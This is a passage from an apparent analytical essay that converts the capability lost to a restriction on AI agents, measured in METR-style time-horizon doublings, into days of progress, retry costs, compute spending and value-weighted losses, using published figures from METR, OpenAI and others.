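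A horizon ratio could also change with model size if larger models had flatter or steeper success curves, even if a restriction lowered the log-odds of success equally at every size. If the restriction added the same small risk of failure to every step, the strongest agents would lose the most. Young's theory and the early results on human feedback suggest instead that the loss might shrink as models grow.

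A constant horizon ratio across model sizes is an assumption, and the available evidence doesn't settle whether the ratio is more likely to rise or fall as models get larger. A developer who has to rely on small models should train pairs at three or more sizes and publish the ratio for each, because two sizes can't show whether a trend changes as models get larger.

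## From lost task length to months of progress and money

Few people can judge whether a loss of 0.29 doublings is large or small, but it converts easily into calendar time:

time lost = doublings lost × doubling time

The doubling time is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. In the running example, a restriction lowers success on 12-hour tasks from 50 to 47 percent, which shortens the model's time horizon by 0.29 doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, the restricted model performs about as well as an unrestricted model from 38 days earlier on the trend.

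### Which doubling time to use

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both the old and the new suite. The table lists these along with the time lost in the running example, calculated from each doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Time lost | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
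| Since 2019 | 196 days | 57 days | 196 days | 57 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 48 days | 131 days | 38 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 31 days | 89 days | 26 days |

The later periods give shorter doubling times partly because progress sped up and partly because of the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

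Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis, though the data could not rule out a bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks. METR's January rates predate its March correction, which shortened recent models' horizons, so the true doubling times are probably slightly longer.

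The doubling time since 2023 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so the running example's loss would be between 31 and 47 days if the horizon ratio were known exactly. The ratio is usually the larger source of error. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions' errors, the interval for a ratio of 0.82 ran from 0.60 to 1.12. At 131 days per doubling, that interval corresponds to a range from a loss of 97 days to a gain of 21 days.

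A loss of this size is similar to some gaps between competitors' models. On the enlarged suite, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released the same spring, had one of 101 minutes. The gap is 0.26 doublings, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it may not be real.

### Newer readings disagree

In November 2026, Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's doubling time was four months. That is close to METR's rate since 2023, and at that pace the loss would be about 35 days.

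Progress at Anthropic may be much faster. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and reported in November that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. The index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

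Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies a doubling about every 63 days, compared with every 120 days before the acceleration. At that rate, the running example's loss would be only 18 days. This rough conversion assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's.

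The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

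On real research work, the doubling time seems to depend heavily on the success threshold. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours give a crude success curve for March 2026 and another for October, if each band is placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. On those curves, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became shallower, and at that pace it would double in about a year and a half.

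A loss of 0.29 doublings would therefore equal about 44 days of progress at the 50 percent threshold and more than five months at the 80 percent threshold. The second figure is very rough because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. But Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also put the 80 percent horizon at around 16 minutes and found it growing far more slowly than METR's trend. A developer should take the doubling time from the same threshold as the horizon ratio and, where possible, from the same kind of work.

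### Why a number of days can mislead

The same loss in task length equals fewer days of progress when progress is faster. With a doubling time of 63 days instead of 196, the loss in the running example is 18 days instead of 57, although the restricted agent fails exactly the same tasks. A company 18 days behind its rivals in a fast-moving field can therefore be as far behind in capability as one 57 days behind in a slow-moving field. The number of doublings lost doesn't depend on the speed of progress, so a developer should publish it beside any figure in days.

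The conversion also assumes that the restriction lowers capability by a fixed number of doublings and does not slow progress. If every later model loses the same 0.29 doublings, the delay stays constant as long as the doubling time does. But restricting agents that help develop the next model could slow development, and the delay would then grow every year.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace. If AI caused all of that increase, a restriction that reduced AI's contribution by 5 percent would slow progress to 1.855 times the earlier pace, or by 2.4 percent. This would add nearly nine days of delay a year. After a little over two years, the accumulated delay would exceed the 18 days lost at the start.

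Nobody knows whether an 18 percent shorter horizon would reduce AI's contribution by 5 percent, by much more or by almost nothing. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. To turn horizons into research speed, someone would have to record how long researchers spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand when they use an agent on tasks of a given length. A restriction that made agents report their failures honestly might even speed up research by reducing the time spent checking.

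### What it costs to try again

If failures are easy to detect, a user can rerun the agent until it succeeds. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. The restriction's cost is then the cost of the extra attempts, whose average number is the increase in 1/p.

This increase has a simple formula. The number 1/p equals 1 plus the odds of failure, and a restriction that lowers the log-odds of success by δ multiplies the odds of failure by e^δ. So

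proportional increase in cost = (1 − p) × (e^δ − 1)

where p is the success rate before the restriction. In the running example δ is 0.12, so the odds of failure rise by about 13 percent. The table shows what that does to the cost of a completed task, if every attempt at it costs the same.

| Human time for the task | Success before and after | Attempts before and after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
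| 15 minutes | 91% to 90% | 1.10 to 1.11 | 1% |
| 1 hour | 82% to 80% | 1.23 to 1.25 | 2% |
| 4 hours | 66% to 63% | 1.52 to 1.58 | 4% |
| 12 hours | 50% to 47% | 2.00 to 2.13 | 6% |
| 30 hours | 37% to 34% | 2.73 to 2.95 | 8% |

A restriction that shortens the horizon by 18 percent raises the cost of one-hour tasks by about 2 percent and the cost of any task by at most 13 percent. The formula doesn't include the slope of the success curve. On a shallower curve, the same drop in success rate from 50 to 47 percent would shorten the horizon much more, but it would still add 6 percent to the cost of tasks whose success rate fell that much.

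OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges outside customers. If all of that time went to tasks that could be retried, a 2 to 6 percent increase would be roughly $50 to $150 per researcher per day.

Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, because an agent fails some tasks near its horizon every time, and rerunning it on those wastes money. Suppose the restriction turned three in every 100 twelve-hour tasks from certain passes into certain failures. A person would have to do those three, which at $100 an hour would cost $3,600, or $36 for each of the 100 tasks. If retries worked, and each attempt cost $100 to run and check, the restriction would add only about $13 to the cost of each completed task.

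### Paying for longer runs

A developer could also try to recover the lost task length by letting the agent use more computing power in a single run. Ord estimated the cost of this from a METR chart of the horizons that several 2025 models reached at different levels of spending. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task would take a person, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

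The hourly cost rises steeply as an agent approaches the limit of its ability. For GPT-5, Ord found that it was about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, which is also his figure for a human software engineer. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for tasks 2.7 times as long. If cost scales with task length in the same way, making up for an 18 percent loss of horizon would take nearly twice the spending.

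Close to a model's limit, recovering the lost 18 percent would take far more spending. Ord treats a model as saturated once 10 percent more spending lengthens its horizon by only 1 percent, and at that point the recovery would take about seven times the spending. Retrying is much cheaper when it works. These cost estimates are uncertain, because METR's costs for OpenAI's models were partly estimated and prices have changed since, but all the agents on the chart showed diminishing returns.

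### Choosing the threshold from the cost of failure

The break-even success rate for using an agent at all indicates which horizon to price. Suppose someone checks every result and a person does the job whenever the agent fails. Using the agent saves money if

p > cost of running and checking the agent / cost of a person doing the job

If running and checking an agent's attempt costs half as much as paying a person to do the task, the agent breaks even at a 50% success rate. Code that must pass an automatic test suite is cheap to check, so the 50% horizon suits it. If attempts are very cheap, even a lower threshold would make sense.

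The calculation changes when nobody notices the failures. If the agent saves an amount s on every task and each unnoticed failure does damage D, it is worth using only if (1 − p) × D is less than s, or

p > 1 − s/D

The table gives the break-even rate for four levels of damage. The third column shows the longest task worth giving to the agent in the running example, and the last shows how much a flat failure rate of 5 percent would shorten it.

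| Damage per unnoticed failure | Success rate needed | Longest worthwhile task | Length lost to a 5% flat failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the saving | 50% | 12 hours | 16% |
| 5 times | 80% | 71 minutes | 38% |
| 10 times | 90% | 18 minutes | 69% |
| 50 times | 98% | 1 minute | All of it |

The 80% horizon is therefore the better one to price for an agent that writes analyses its users will only skim. METR says some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. Horizons at such high success rates, including the one in the last row of the table, can't yet be measured reliably, so a developer would do better to count failures on short tasks directly.

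Customers who retry failed tasks lose proportionally more on long tasks, as the table of retry costs shows, but the pattern reverses for customers who trust the results without checking. In the running example, the number of failures rises by 10 percent on one-hour tasks and by only 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, so the damage from unnoticed failures increases proportionally more on short tasks.

### Other units for the same loss

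A capability index covers more kinds of work than a software horizon, so it could reveal a loss in areas such as mathematics or general knowledge. At five points per doubling, the running example's loss is about 1.4 ECI points. dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index between internal and public models with the same date, and converted them to about three weeks of progress. An index can still hide a severe loss on one type of task, because it averages over many benchmarks.

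Equal numbers of points also may not represent equal amounts of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of constant size. Lewis accepts that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but doubts that it can show how much better. If Lewis is right, a developer can learn from benchmark scores or horizons that a restriction made the model worse, but can't conclude that a loss of two points, or of two doublings, is twice as bad as a loss of one.

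A developer could instead estimate how much less training compute would have produced an unrestricted model as weak as the restricted one. If it were 10 percent, the restriction would have wasted a tenth of the training compute, which is easy to convert into money. A horizon doesn't measure this loss. But the estimate requires training several unrestricted models with different amounts of compute, and it goes out of date as training methods improve. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who says that better use of compute appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

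That essay discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity changes smoothly and doesn't require human completion times. But Pachocki would measure it on the base model, before any further training, so it would miss every restriction added afterwards. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart because most of the progress between them came after pretraining. Perplexity would be more useful for measuring the effect of restrictions on pretraining itself, such as removing dangerous material from the data. Zvi also objects that scores depend on how each model splits text into pieces, but two versions of one model would normally split it the same way.

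Weighting success by the value of each task comes closest to measuring what a customer loses. Suppose a customer has one 12-hour job worth $1,200 and 48 quarter-hour jobs worth $25 each, and the agent performs as in the running example. A uniform fall of 0.12 in log-odds would cost the customer about $48 of completed work, while a flat failure rate of 5 percent would cost about $85. If the customer had only the 12-hour job, the uniform fall would cost more, with an expected loss of $36 compared with $30 for the flat failure rate. The change in horizon would be the same for both customers. A drawback of weighting by value is that another developer with different customers would calculate a different cost for the same restriction.

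Another way to value the loss is to ask users. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. A developer could let researchers try the restricted and unrestricted versions of an agent, without telling them which is which, and ask how much compute they would trade to use one instead of the other. Their answers would reflect the time they spent checking and correcting the agent's work, which a horizon does not measure. However, people may misjudge how much an agent helps them.
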